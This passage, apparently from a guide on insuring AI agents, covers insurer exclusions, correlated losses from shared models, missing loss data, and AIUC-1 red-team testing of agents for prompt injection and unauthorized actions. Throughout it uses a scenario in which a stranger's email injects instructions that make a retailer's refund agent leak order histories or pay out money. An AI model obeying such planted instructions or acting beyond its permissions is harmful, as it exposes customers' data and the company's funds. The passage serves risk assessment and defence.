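Some insurers have clarified their policies. Hinton describes a Coalition add-on, introduced in March 2024, that covers AI-related failures of computer security and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. It doesn't cover faulty AI output in general. In September 2026 Beazley added wording on how its cyber policy treats AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). The retailer should get written confirmation that this wording applies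 to attacks on its own agent as well as attacks carried out with AI.

Leung and colleagues coded insurers' public statements, including marketing, and warn that their results don't predict which claims an insurer would pay. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL named four ways AI could cause a loss (a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output and an outage at an AI provider) but didn't specify which policy would pay for each.

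### Reading insurers' caution

An insurer can exclude a risk with a low average cost if the losses could all occur at once, so an exclusion does not necessarily mean that the insurer expects high losses on average.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $2 million theft through an AI assistant. If the thefts are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year and rarely more than 17. It can plan for $20 million in claims and keep a reserve for bad years. If all 1,000 companies use the same assistant and one flaw exposes them together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $2 billion about once a century. The average is still $20 million a year, but the insurer might not survive a $2 billion loss. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few models the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. For systems that combine private data,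 untrusted content and a way to send data out, they recommend controls before insurance.

Insurers also lack the data to set a price. CSIS says data on the frequency and size of AI losses is missing, and wants NIST to run an incident database to supply it. Munich Re has insured companies against declining model performance since 2018, so it presumably has claims records, but these wouldn't help much with attacks. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that the risk from agents is largely unpriced in existing policies. A CISO therefore can't use an insurance premium to estimate the likelihood of prompt injection.

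Lawsuits and public incidents are easier to count, but most involve other risks. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits RAND examined, 60 percent concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 84 percent involved misinformation or deepfakes. That category combines chatbot errors with fake videos made by criminals, so it doesn't show how much harm companies' own systems cause.

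*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. The mix of incidents may also explain this figure. If most of those incidents were deepfakes and false statements, one wouldn't expect a login control to have stopped them. The figure is a poor argument against restricting what the refund agent can do. The article is about Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

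*Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2026) argues that even the most relevant policies leave significant AI harms uncovered, and Kenneally thinks many companies have lost cover without realizing it. Abraham and Sharkey are much less worried. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that existing liability policies already cover AI without naming it, and they predict that express cover will grow as cyber insurance did, into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may be right about the next decade, but the retailer has to renew next year, when an insurer can end the unnamed cover by adding a one-page exclusion.

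### Insurance that starts with a test

CSIS says insurers currently can't see which models a company runs, what it uses them for, how it governs them or whether its controls exist. Insurers want to know these things before they offer cover. Beazley's underwriters now ask a structured set of questions about AI governance. The retailer could answer many of them from a good intake form. It should answer carefully, because an insurer that discovers a false statement may refuse to pay.

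AIUC-1 replaces some of these questions with tests. AI News' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its agents after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including prompt injection and unauthorized actions. Insurers can see how the agents behave under attack before insuring them, which is a clear improvement on relying on a supplier's word.

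The number of tests is less reassuring than it looks. If ElevenLabs spread them evenly, each category got about 417. Suppose that every injection test failed to trick the agent. By the rule of thumb for zero events, the true success rate could still be as high as:

3 / 417 ≈ 0.7 percent

At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about half the time. The calculation also assumes that real attackers use the same kinds of attack as the testers, and a skilled attacker won't. The estimate may be good enough for an insurer with many customers, which only needs to tell better agents from worse ones, but the retailer still needs its refund limit.

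AIUC's position is also unusual because it launched the standard and sells insurance for AI. It has a strong reason to make the tests strict, since an insurer pays for failures, but as a startup that needs customers, it also has a reason to make them easy enough to pass. Only several years of claims will show which incentive matters more.

Coverage limits on AI policies remain low. CSIS puts the highest at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is plenty for a $2 million theft but not for a large class action. The retailer should also check who holds the policy, because insurance that the supplier bought may pay the supplier's legal costs but not the retailer's.

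### Renewal

The software contract and the insurance policy will probably come up for renewal on different dates, and both can change without an obvious announcement. By the time the software contract renews, the supplier may have switched models or given the agent new tools, so the retailer should rerun its test email and compare the agent's current permissions with the ones it approved. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover for AI through definitions, revised standard wording or application questions, without a conspicuous AI exclusion. The retailer's broker should compare the old and new policies line by line and check whether each would cover the loss if a stranger's email made the agent send out customers' order histories.
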